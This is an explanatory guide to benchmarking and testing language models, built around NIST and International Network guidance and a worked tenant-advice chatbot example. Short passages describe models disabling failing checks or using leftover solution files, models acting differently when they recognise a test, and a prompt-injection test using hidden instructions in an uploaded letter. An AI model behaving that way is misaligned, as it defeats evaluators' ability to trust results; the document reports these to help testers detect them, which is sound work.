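Two official documents set out how to run a benchmark on a language model. The first is NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST announced it on 30 January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which described the practices as preliminary and invited comments until 31 March. NIST's list of updates showed no final version in early December 2026. The second is the *Best Practice* guide for outside evaluators, issued in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network consists of nine countries and the European Union, and its guide builds on the American draft.

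The American draft and the International Network's guidance both concern tests that software can score automatically. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that, according to the American draft, such tests are best for structured tasks with verifiable answers that stay stable over time. They work less well for subjective tasks or work that people and the system do together. The International Network leaves the testing of agents and deliberate attacks on safeguards to other guidance.

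Suppose an advice service for tenants is choosing a model to answer questions about housing law. Its evaluators first set the objective, such as choosing between two models or checking that one meets a minimum standard. They then define the construct, the ability they want to measure. "Identifying the rules that apply to a tenant's written account of a problem" is a better construct than "legal knowledge", which is too vague, but it combines understanding the account with knowing the law. The International Network recommends measuring such components separately where possible, so that evaluators do not mistake a misread message for ignorance of the law.

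The third step is to choose a benchmark. A bar examination, for example, is only a proxy for real cases, because its questions are tidy and its candidates choose from a list of answers. Evaluators should read some of the benchmark's questions themselves and check how answers are scored. They should also consider whether the difficulty suits the models, whether there are enough questions and whether the questions could have been in the models' training data. If no public set fits, the service can write questions from its own past cases. Teams in several of the industries that Pan and colleagues studied started with a small set of trusted questions and answers, then added real user interactions after expert review.

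The evaluators then write a protocol that fixes the questions, the prompts and the scoring method. They should score both models in the same way, but the prompts can differ because a prompt that suits one model may make another perform badly. If the service will use the same prompt whichever model it buys, it should test with that prompt. If it will adapt the prompt to the model it buys, it should test each model with a prompt adapted to that model.

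Elicitation means finding the settings that bring out a model's ability, and evaluators can easily overdo it. If they try 30 prompts and report the best score, that score partly reflects luck on those particular questions. The International Network therefore divides the questions into three separate sets: 2 to 5 questions for exploring the model's behaviour, 70% to 80% of the total for adjusting prompts and settings, and 20% to 30% for the reported result. From 200 questions, the advice service might use 4 for exploration, 150 for tuning and 46 for the final score.

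Forty-six questions are not many for a decision that affects thousands of tenants. The number of questions in each set matters more than the percentages, which are only a starting point. With 5,000 questions, the service could tune on a few hundred and keep the rest for the final test, but with 200 it might tune less. It should choose settings that it will deploy, since a score that depends on an expensive setting is of little use if the service plans to use a cheaper one.

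Evaluators run a small trial before the full run to find faults in the test. They compare early results with published scores, because a hosting company may serve a weakened copy of a model or configure it wrongly. They keep complete records of inputs, outputs and settings. The International Network also recommends several attempts at each question, because a model's output can vary even when its randomness setting is zero.

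The method of combining repeated attempts at a question can greatly change the result. For example, a model might have a 60% chance of answering any question correctly on each of three independent attempts.

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all attempts | 0.6 | 60% |
| At least one attempt right | 1 − 0.4³ | 93.6% |
| Majority of attempts right | 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ | 64.8% |
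| All attempts right | 0.6³ | 21.6% |

Two models can both average 60% over repeated runs of a benchmark, even if one gets the same questions right every time and the other does not. The consistent model would score 60% under every scoring rule, and it is much easier to deploy because the service can find the questions it fails and send them to a human adviser. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues for requiring repeated runs for this reason. Its researchers tested 14 frontier models over more than 500 benchmark runs and found only marginal improvement in overall reliability among models released from early 2024 to late 2025, although accuracy had risen steadily. Newer models may be more reliable, but an evaluator should measure their consistency instead of inferring it from accuracy.

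### Checking the automatic grader

If the evaluators use another language model as a judge, as the GOV.UK Chat team did, they have to give it a detailed marking guide and compare its scores with human marks. For example, housing lawyers could mark 200 of the answers that the judge has already scored.

| | Judge passes the answer | Judge fails the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers say it is right | 152 | 8 | 160 |
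| Lawyers say it is wrong | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 164 | 36 | 200 |

The judge agrees with the lawyers on 180 answers, or 90%. That sounds better than it is, because a judge that passed everything would agree on 80%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides the result by the most that could remain:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

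Chance agreement is 0.80 × 0.82 + 0.20 × 0.18, or about 0.69, so kappa is about 0.68. A more practical concern is that the judge passes 12 of the 40 wrong answers, or 30%. Its overall pass rate of 82% is close to the lawyers' 80% only because it also fails some good answers.

The lawyers' sample can also be used to correct the judge's overall pass rate. If the judge passes 84% of 5,000 further answers, and its pass rate in the sample was two percentage points higher than the lawyers', the corrected estimate is 82%. This is the basic idea of prediction-powered inference, one of the techniques the International Network suggests. The correction works only if the lawyers' sample resembles the other answers. When comparing two models, evaluators should check the judge separately on each, since it may overrate one model's style more than the other's. The correction applies only to the overall rate,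 so it doesn't help a tenant who receives a wrong answer that the judge passed.

Finally, the report should give the uncertainty of the scores and limit its claims to what the benchmark measured. NIST has published separate statistical guidance on this uncertainty.

### Contamination and blind test data

A careful procedure can still produce a misleading score if benchmark questions, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. This is called contamination. Suppose a model can answer 60% of new questions of a certain kind but has memorised the answers to 30% of the benchmark. Its expected score is 0.30 × 100% + 0.70 × 60%, or 72%, which is 12 points higher than its expected score on new questions in use. Von Laszewski and colleagues blame memorisation of fixed benchmarks for a drastic difference between scores and real-world performance.

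A model can also find answers during the test. Smith reports that the American draft treats internet access as an especially important choice because a model may search for the benchmark. The International Network adds that models can also use solution files left in the test environment or disable checks that their code fails. Evaluators can remove unnecessary access, isolate the environment and search the records for cheating.

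Keeping test questions secret is the main remedy for contamination in training. In July 2026, NIST (2026) published a road map for its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme that tests models on blind data in a closed environment. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* explains that data owners contribute non-public datasets, each with a meaningful task, and developers submit models for testing. NIST planned the first evaluations for August 2026, with image analysis tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

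PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that AITE will expand in four phases, the first of which accepts only a limited number of outside models and tasks. PYMNTS also reports that NIST warned against reading too much into early results from so few datasets. For now, a housing adviser or a hospital will probably find nothing in the programme that matches its work.

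Confidentiality can be a problem because developers do not want to hand over a valuable model and test owners do not want to reveal their questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in benchmarks of proprietary models.

If a benchmark's questions are secret, outsiders cannot check whether they are sensible and have to trust whoever wrote them. Publishing a few retired questions helps. A secret test can also become less reliable over time, because a developer who submits many versions can learn from the scores which changes raise them. An agency that has its own unpublished cases can test the system on those instead, provided that its contract stops the supplier from training on them. If a model does much better on a public benchmark than on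 comparable private questions, contamination is a likely explanation.

### Saturated tests and wrong answer keys

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so highly that it no longer separates them. If one model gets 97% and another 98%, the difference may come from a few ambiguous questions. Evaluators who want to choose between the two need harder questions. They can keep the old set to detect weak models and to check whether an update has damaged a basic ability.

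Errors in an answer key can keep a perfect system from scoring 100%. If the key is wrong for 5% of the questions, a perfect system will score about 95%, and a system that scores 99% has probably learned some of the errors. Errors in the key also distort measures of how well a system predicts its own success. Researchers at Princeton University found that on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks, agents that had confidently solved a task looked overconfident when errors in the key caused their solutions to be marked wrong. On a checked subset without the known errors, these measures improved for almost every agent.

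Experts can correct errors in the reference standard by reviewing the questions that good systems fail. They should also review a random sample of the answers marked right, without knowing which system gave them. If they review just the failures, their corrections can only raise the scores, which introduces a bias.

### Construct validity

Even a fresh benchmark with a perfect answer key can have low construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A model might pass the housing lawyers' examination and still give poor advice, because tenants leave out important facts and the examination never requires the candidate to ask for them. The model's score would be accurate but would not support the claim that it can advise tenants.

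Automatic scoring can make this problem worse. The International Network warns that it draws evaluators towards whatever a machine can mark easily. Checking whether an answer cites the correct law is much easier than checking whether a worried tenant would know what to do next. A final score can also miss serious faults in the steps the system took. When researchers at Princeton University examined full records from τ-bench, they found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. Final accuracy scores would not have revealed this.

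Evaluators can improve construct validity by basing each task on something the system will do in use and by stating what the test leaves out. They can also compare the test scores with a more direct measure. For example, the advice service might ask experienced advisers to rate complete conversations from a small pilot. If models that do well on the benchmark also receive better ratings, the benchmark is a reasonable screening test. If not, the service should give more weight to the advisers' ratings, even though these cost more and cover fewer conversations.

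### Models that behave differently when tested

Evaluators who rely on benchmarks assume that a model will behave in use as it did in the test. That assumption can fail if something in the input suggests an evaluation, such as an artificial story, a familiar question format or four lettered answers. The model might then be more careful than usual, or refuse a request that it would normally accept. The International Network treats this as a threat to external validity, the degree to which test results carry over to real conditions.

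Some models write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. Evaluators can check a search tool against human readers, then use it to find such remarks in the records and report how often they occur. The absence of such remarks does not show that a model was unaware of the test, and measuring unexpressed awareness is still an open research question.

A more practical defence is to make the test resemble ordinary work. The advice service could use real messages with personal details removed, keep the spelling mistakes and irrelevant remarks, and send the messages through the same interface that tenants will use. It could then compare the results with those from a supervised pilot on similar cases. If there were a large gap, the service would have to explain it before relying on the benchmark score. The model might have recognised the test, or the tenants in the pilot might have had harder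 problems.

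## How many tests are enough

Suppose the advice service for tenants requires its system to answer 90% of questions correctly, and the system passes 460 of 500 test cases. Its score of 92% is above the pass mark, but the 500 cases are only a sample of the questions tenants might ask. A system that gets exactly 90% of all such questions right would score 92% or more on about 8% of samples this size, because some samples happen to be easier than others. The service therefore has to work out which true pass rates could plausibly have produced the score.

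### The interval around a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of questions. If a share p of n independent cases pass, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is √(p(1 − p)/n). The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score:

0.92 ± 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 500) = 0.92 ± 0.024, or 89.6% to 94.4%.

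If the service repeated the test many times with fresh cases, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true pass rate. This interval extends below 90%, so the service has not yet shown that the system meets the requirement.

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which works well only for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small test sets with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails when scores are at the extremes. A system that answers 20 questions out of 20 correctly gets an interval from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula included in common statistical software. The Wilson interval for 20 out of 20 runs from 84% to 100%. For 460 out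 of 500 it runs from about 89% to 94%, so the verdict stays the same.

If the service had kept only 46 questions for its final test and the system had answered 42 correctly, the Wilson interval would run from 80% to 97%, which is too wide to show much about the system's accuracy.

With 500 cases, the system needs 464 passes to bring the lower end of its Wilson interval above 90%. With about 870 cases, a score of 92% is enough. But a system with a true pass rate of 92% scores below 92% about half the time, so 870 cases give it only an even chance of meeting the requirement. About 1,670 cases raise that chance to 80%. The chance that a test detects a real difference is its power, which depends heavily on how far the true pass rate is from the 90% mark. A system with a true pass rate of 95% needs only about 240 cases for 80% power. An evaluator can calculate the number of cases needed before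 testing, using a pilot to guess the true rate.

### When nothing fails

For severe failures, the criterion is usually a very low failure rate and the test often finds no failures at all. If each of n independent tests has a probability p of failing, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

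When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives the rule of three, p ≈ 3/n. A system that passes all 300 tests could still have a failure rate of about 1%, and showing that the rate is under 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact figures as 299 and 2,995.

GOV.UK Chat's guardrails stopped all 508 attempts to trick the system. By this rule, that result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 1 in 170. Even that limit assumes independent attempts on one version, but the attempts came from two pilots with different versions.

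A requirement for no failures can also reject good systems. If the limit is 0.1% and the system's true failure rate is 0.02%, it has only a 55% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. A larger test can allow one failure. At most one failure in about 4,750 tests also shows that the rate is under 0.1%, and the same system would have a 75% chance of passing. The team has to choose between these plans in advance, because extending the test only after a failure appears gives a weak system extra chances to pass.

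### Repeated runs and the Princeton study

If a system completes a task 90% of the time and the runs are independent, it has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row. An agent that does this task unattended once a day will probably fail at least once within eight days. For a 90% chance of eight straight successes, it would have to succeed on 98.7% of runs.

Running a task a few times gives little information about how often the model succeeds at it. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%. Repeats are more informative when averaged over many tasks, but they cannot replace new questions. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from variation in the model's answers, and only the second part shrinks with repetition. In Miller's example, where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly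 from 0 to 1 across questions, running every question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. On those assumptions, 500 questions run ten times each are about as informative as 1,250 questions run once, but they require scoring 5,000 answers instead of 1,250.

The final version of the Princeton study of agents, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), measures this variation directly. The researchers ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. They also used the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, the customer service benchmark, that remained after a check for errors.

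The consistency score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all five have the same result, 0.36 if four do, and 0.04 if only three do. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives averages from 0.55 to 0.87 for the 15 agents. These replace the figures in an earlier preprint, which were too low because a mistake in the formula gave every task with mixed results a zero.

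An approver has to read consistency and accuracy together, because an agent can be consistently wrong. The least accurate agent in the tracker (16.7%) scores 0.80 for consistency because it fails many of the same tasks every time. The most accurate agent (80.0%) scores only slightly higher, at 0.85.

Rabanser and colleagues also measured three other aspects of reliability:

- **Robustness** is how well accuracy holds up when conditions change. Most agents coped well with tool errors that the researchers introduced on purpose, but some lost much more accuracy than others when the researchers reworded the instructions.
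- **Predictability** is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Newer models estimate their overall success rate better, but on GAIA they have not become noticeably better at telling which tasks they will fail. Such an agent cannot reliably pass its hard cases to a person.
- **Safety** depends on how often an agent breaks a rule and how serious the breach is. The researchers keep it out of the overall reliability score, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

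*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a later framework, adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on their surroundings or retain memory.

The final version adds models released up to mid-2026, and overall reliability still lags behind accuracy. Reliability has improved a little on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. An agent that is always right is also consistent, but no agent in the tracker exceeds 80% accuracy. The evidence is also narrower than the conclusion. The two benchmarks cover few of the jobs that agents do, and each τ-bench task accounts for almost four percentage points of the τ-bench score. The researchers used only one supporting program per benchmark, and another could give different results.

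The reliability a system needs depends on whether someone checks its output. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable when it works unsupervised.

### Paired comparison and non-inferiority

When a system is judged against a baseline, both scores have sampling error. Evaluators can remove much of this error from the comparison by giving both systems the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. A hard question tends to lower both scores, so its effect largely cancels out. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance because it needs no extra tests.

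Suppose the advice service wants to replace its present model with a cheaper one and will accept a loss in accuracy of less than three percentage points. It sets this margin before testing, based on the harm that wrong answers do. Both models then answer the same 1,000 questions.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present model right | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Present model wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
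| Total | 895 | 105 | 1,000 |

The new model scores 0.5 points lower. Only the 85 questions on which the models disagree affect the standard error of the difference:

√(45 + 40 − (45 − 40)²/1,000) / 1,000 = 0.0092, or 0.92 points.

The 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.3 to +1.3 points. The whole interval is above −3, so the service has shown non-inferiority, meaning that the new model is not worse by more than the 3-point margin. If the service had treated the scores as coming from separate sets of questions instead of pairing them, the interval would have run from −3.2 to +2.2 points, and the same answers would not have shown non-inferiority.

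A finding of "no significant difference" is much weaker. With only 50 questions and the same rates of disagreement, the interval would run from about −9 to +8 points, so the difference would not be significant, but the new model could still be far worse. The fewer questions evaluators use, the less likely they are to find a significant difference, which makes it especially easy to conclude wrongly from a small test that the two models are equally good.

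Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions a comparison needs. In one example, detecting a three-point difference with 80% power takes 969 questions, which is the basis for the advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. That example assumes that a model's answers don't vary between runs. If they vary as much as in another of Miller's examples, and each model answers every question once, the formula gives nearly 3,900. With 198 questions, going from one run to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from about 13 points to 7.5.

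*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a paired design, limits fixed in advance and a check on the test itself. For this check, evaluators compare two samples from the same model, where they know there is no real difference, so if the method detects one, something is wrong with the test.

### Related cases and imperfect judges

All these calculations assume the cases are independent, but test sets often contain groups of similar ones. A team might write 50 tenants' stories and ask ten questions about each. If the system misreads a story, it may get several of the ten questions wrong.

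The usual correction is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in a group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With ten questions per story and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 500 cases give about as much information as 263 independent ones. The interval around the 92% score widens to 88.7%–95.3%. Miller found that allowing for groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Evaluators can also allow for groups by resampling whole groups, but Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction is unreliable when the test set is small.

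Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model. For 4 of 328 prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, but the report doesn't include how many of those 1,640 responses were harmful, so it leaves out the rate per response, which matters most to users.

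Adding test cases also cannot remove scoring errors. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that the uncertainty an AI judge contributes stays the same however many questions evaluators add. Suppose a judge catches only 70% of wrong answers, like the one the housing lawyers checked. If it reports no failures in 3,000 tests, the upper limit on the true failure rate is 0.1% / 0.7, or 0.14%, and showing a rate under 0.1% takes about 4,300 tests. The 70% is an estimate from 40 wrong answers, with an interval of 55% to 82%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a certification test that accounts for this uncertainty by using a stricter pass mark when the sample used to check the judge is small.

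Prompt wording is another source of error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) states that intervals based only on rerunning the same test give a lower bound on uncertainty, because they leave out variation from the prompt and the choice of judge. When its analysis accounted for differences between prompts, the intervals of all neighbouring models on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard overlapped substantially. When an AI judge did the scoring, averaging over several judges reduced variance more than any other single change.

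### Many criteria at once

The more checks an evaluator runs, the higher the chance of a false alarm. If a new version is no worse than the old one, and the evaluator runs independent checks on 20 groups of users, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of checks, so each of the 20 checks uses a 0.25% threshold. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that applies such corrections when comparing many models on many benchmarks, along with the adjustments for pairing and grouping.

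Sign-off usually requires a system to meet every criterion, so each added criterion makes it more likely that a good system will be wrongly rejected. If a good system has a 90% chance of passing the test for each of ten independent criteria, it has only a 35% chance of passing all ten. Teams with many criteria therefore need to test more cases for each one or reduce the number of criteria. Adding criteria does not make a wrong approval more likely, because a system that truly fails one criterion can be approved only if it passes that test by luck.

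Repeated attempts make it more likely that a system that should fail will pass. If such a system has a 5% chance of passing each time, a team that submits it five times with fresh cases has a 23% chance of getting at least one pass. The approver should see the number of attempts as well as the last result.

### NIST AI 800-3 on the two meanings of accuracy

The intervals so far describe how the system would do on questions beyond the test set, which is not always what evaluators want to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set.

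If the tenants' system gives the same answers every time, its benchmark accuracy of 92% on the 500 cases has no sampling error, but its generalised accuracy still has an interval from about 89% to 94%. A pharmacy whose software must recognise a fixed list of 200 dangerous drug combinations needs benchmark accuracy because it can test them all, whereas the advice service needs generalised accuracy because it cannot foresee every question.

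To estimate these quantities, Keller and colleagues use generalised linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. A simple version has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b,

where p is the chance of a right answer, a is the AI model's ability and b is an adjustment for the question. The method treats the adjustments as random draws from a bell-shaped distribution and estimates its spread from the results. An AI model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance on an average question (b = 0) and a 62% chance on a harder one (b = −1.5). Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes the same idea in defence testing, where it accounts for good and bad days and still lets testers generalise beyond the few days they observed.

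The researchers applied the method to 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, which test science, reasoning and knowledge in several languages. According to NIST's *New Report*, the usual formula gave intervals for benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond that were much too wide. Its intervals for generalised accuracy were valid, but repeated runs narrowed them and the mixed model narrowed them further. The accuracy estimates hardly changed. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, so a buyer can know which did better on the benchmark without knowing which would do better on similar questions.

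The mixed model also separates variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. On two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading simple tables and the other about spotting invalid arguments, a set of models averaged about 83%. Results varied more between questions on the table task and more between runs on the arguments task. An evaluator would therefore gain more from adding questions to the table task and from adding runs on the arguments task.

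These gains depend on extra assumptions about the data, only some of which evaluators can check.

### What a clean red-team result can prove

In red-team evaluations, testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and they often report that nothing harmful happened. Kaur calculates how much such a result should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose the evaluator thinks the system is equally likely to produce harmful output on 1% of prompts or on 0.5%. After 520 prompts without a failure, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to 44%, because neither rate is likely to produce many failures in 520 prompts.

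Kaur converts this into the number of independent tests that would all have to pass. "Odds" means the odds of the rate at the top of the column against half that rate.

| What the clean result would achieve | Harm rate 1% | Harm rate 0.1% | Harm rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Keep the chance of missing a system with this rate below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
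| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The right row depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts with even odds that the system is safe, and considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs the last row.

Kaur compared eight published test suites with these requirements. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed for a harm rate of 1%, but the largest has 2,100, fewer than the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. Comparing two models is harder than putting an upper limit on one model's harm rate. Detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,700 prompts for each model, more than any of the suites contains.

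Skilled testers can learn more from fewer attempts. If a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and only 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign lowers the probability that the system is unsafe from 50% to 10%. If it would also succeed against 85% of safe systems, the probability falls only to 40%. A high success rate alone does not make a campaign informative. Testers also need to know how often it succeeds against a system known to be unsafe, and few developers report this. A campaign of 100 attempts, each building on the last, counts as one trial in this calculation.

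The calculations are sound, but their inputs are uncertain because Kaur assumes the harm rates. More fundamentally, a clean result applies only to the kind of prompts tested. The prompts in two well-known suites, AdvBench and HarmBench, were about three times as similar to one another as to a sample of real chatbot conversations. That sample represents ordinary use, so the comparison does not show whether the suites resemble real attacks.

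More testing becomes impractical for the rarest harms. In Kaur's comparison, even 100,000 clean tests do not halve the odds if the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, and Kaur argues that developers should then rely on other kinds of evidence. An agency worried that an agent might empty a bank account once in 100,000 tasks would find it cheaper to block the agent from making large payments than to run the 300,000 tests that the rule of three requires.

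## Running formal tests on the whole system

Formal tests of the whole system cover the parts around the model and how they work together. These parts include the search software, the interface, the logs, the switch that turns everything off and the block on large payments that is meant to protect an account. A benchmark score gives no evidence about whether that block works.

Suppose the advice service for tenants has chosen its model and built a chatbot that answers from housing leaflets. Search software picks five passages from the leaflets, the model writes a reply that cites them, and a filter checks the reply before the tenant sees it. Tenants can upload a letter from their landlord, and an adviser can take over any conversation.

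### A test campaign from freeze to retest

To start the test campaign, the team freezes the version by recording the exact model, system prompt, search and filter settings, interface and a dated copy of the leaflets under one version number. Teams can easily forget the leaflets because staff edit them without touching any software. But a new leaflet can push the right passage out of the top five search results, so later edits need their own checks.

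Next, the team installs this version in the advice service's own test environment, because a supplier's demonstration site will have different data, access rights and network settings. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends a staging environment with the same configuration and software dependencies as the live one. FINOS, whose guidance uses a similar chatbot as an example, suggests a test data store that contains known facts. Invented facts are especially useful. If a test leaflet gives residents of a made-up town 37 days to appeal and the chatbot answers "37 days", that number must have come from the leaflet, whereas an answer of "28 days" probably came from the model's training data.

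The team then writes test cases and links each one to a requirement or a risk.

| Requirement or risk | Test case | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement: advice follows current guidance | The collection holds an old and a new leaflet on one topic | The reply gives the new rule and cites the new leaflet |
| Requirement: no advice without a source | No leaflet covers the question | The chatbot gives no advice and offers an adviser |
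| Risk: a tenant misses a court hearing | The tenant mentions a hearing tomorrow | The chatbot alerts an adviser in every run |
| Risk: a hostile document alters the advice | An uploaded letter contains hidden instructions | The advice is the same as without them |

Tracing each risk to a test case shows which risks are untested. Criterion 93 of the Australian standard recommends this kind of tracing, along with measuring code coverage, the share of the program's code that runs during testing. Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly the model has been tested, because a single question about damp might run every line of the chatbot's code and leave its advice on evictions and deposits untested. Criterion 95 requires people to check that the tests themselves are correct, consistent and complete, which is especially important if a language model wrote them.

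The team first runs a few simple cases to check the installation. It then works through the plan, repeating each case as often as its sample-size calculation requires. For every run, it saves the version number, the input, the passages found, the reply, the response time and the verdict. The saved passages let an engineer see whether a wrong answer came from the search or the model. If the search server was down for an hour by accident, the team should repeat every run from that hour, including those that passed.

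Testers classify each defect by the harm it could do, so a wrong court deadline in 1 run out of 20 is critical, while a misspelt heading in every run is minor. Boban's example is a test report with 5 critical issues and 12 minor ones. Sometimes the test is wrong, for instance because its pass rule relies on an outdated leaflet. Someone outside the development team should approve any correction to a pass rule, because developers could easily hide a real failure by blaming the test.

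Any repair creates a new version, which the team freezes before retesting. The team reruns the failed cases, adds new variants of them and repeats many of the cases that passed. The variants show whether the developers fixed the underlying problem or only the specific case they saw. The repeated cases reveal side effects. For example, the developers might fix the missed hearing by instructing the model to alert an adviser whenever a tenant mentions a court. The hearing case would then pass, but everyone who asked about court fees would also join the advisers' queue. The team records any unfixed defects in the risk mitigation plan.

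### What ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 adds

Most of these steps come from ordinary software testing. The ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series sets international standards for test processes, test documents and techniques for designing test cases. *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, 2025), a technical specification, applies the series to AI systems. Teams that follow it must still use the processes and documentation in the 29119 series.

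Its clearest addition is two levels of testing, one for data and one for the model, which usually come after unit testing and before integration testing.

| Test level | What the team tests | Example for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Individual pieces of code | The code that divides leaflets into passages |
| Data quality (added) | The data used to produce the model | Any examples used to adapt the model to housing advice |
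| Model (added) | The model on its own | Replies to passages that the testers supply |
| Integration | Connections between parts | Passages reach the model complete and in order |
| System | The complete system | A question goes in and a checked reply comes out |
| Acceptance | Suitability for its users | Tenants and advisers try the chatbot |

An organisation that buys its model usually cannot inspect the training data. The advice service can still make similar checks on its leaflets, such as looking for missing topics and contradictory versions.

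The specification also lists specialist tests and coverage measures for data and models, and makes risk the main basis for choosing among them. The team identifies the risks, judges how likely and how serious each one is, ranks them and picks a suitable treatment. For outdated advice, the treatment might be a review of the leaflets, which the specification would class as static testing because it doesn't require running the system. ISO/IEC note that testing cannot treat every risk, and that treating one risk can increase another. A stricter filter, for example, might block abusive replies but also block help for a tenant who describes domestic violence.

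Companion documents cover red teaming and text-generating systems, so a team with a chatbot will need more than this one specification.

### Deciding whether an answer is right

The pass rules above assume that somebody can tell a right reply from a wrong one. Sometimes a program can do this, and FINOS recommends having it check whether a reply contains or leaves out certain information instead of expecting an exact match. The team could require "37 days" to appear in the reply, although "you do not have 37 days" would also pass. For most real questions, no program can check the reply, and experts can mark only a sample. This is called the test oracle problem. An earlier technical report on testing AI-based systems, ISO/IEC (2020), has a section on it.

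Criterion 92 requires agencies to define how they will decide whether a test has passed. Its notes suggest repeated runs, comparison with a reference system and metamorphic tests.

A test with repeated runs might require the chatbot to give the right deadline in at least 19 of 20 runs and never give a later one. A tenant who relies on a late deadline could lose their home, while an early one might only make them rush. Repetition deals with varying output, but it solves only part of the oracle problem because someone still has to know the right deadline.

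Suppose the team compares the chatbot with a reference system, in this case the advisers' replies to 300 past enquiries. If the chatbot's replies differ in substance on 40 of them, a housing lawyer can review those 40 instead of all 300. Some of the differences will be due to the advisers' mistakes. This method cannot find errors that the chatbot and the advisers share, so the lawyer should also review a sample of the replies that agree.

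### A worked metamorphic test

A metamorphic test checks how outputs relate to one another. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, illustrate the idea with the square function, for which x² = (−x)². A tester who doesn't know the square of 3.7 can still check that a program gives the same result for 3.7 and −3.7. In general, a metamorphic relation has the form

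if R(x₁, x₂) holds between two inputs, then S(f(x₁), f(x₂)) must hold between their outputs,

where f is the system under test. The test fails if the inputs have the relation R but the outputs lack the relation S.

For the chatbot, the tester starts with a source question: "I rent by the week. How much notice must my landlord give before raising the rent?" The chatbot answers "one month". The tester then changes the question in known ways and compares the replies.

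| Follow-up question | Expected relation | Reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question in other words | Same notice period | One month | Pass |
| The same question plus "I live on the third floor" | Same notice period | Two months | Fail |
| "By the year" instead of "by the week" | Different notice period | One month | Fail |

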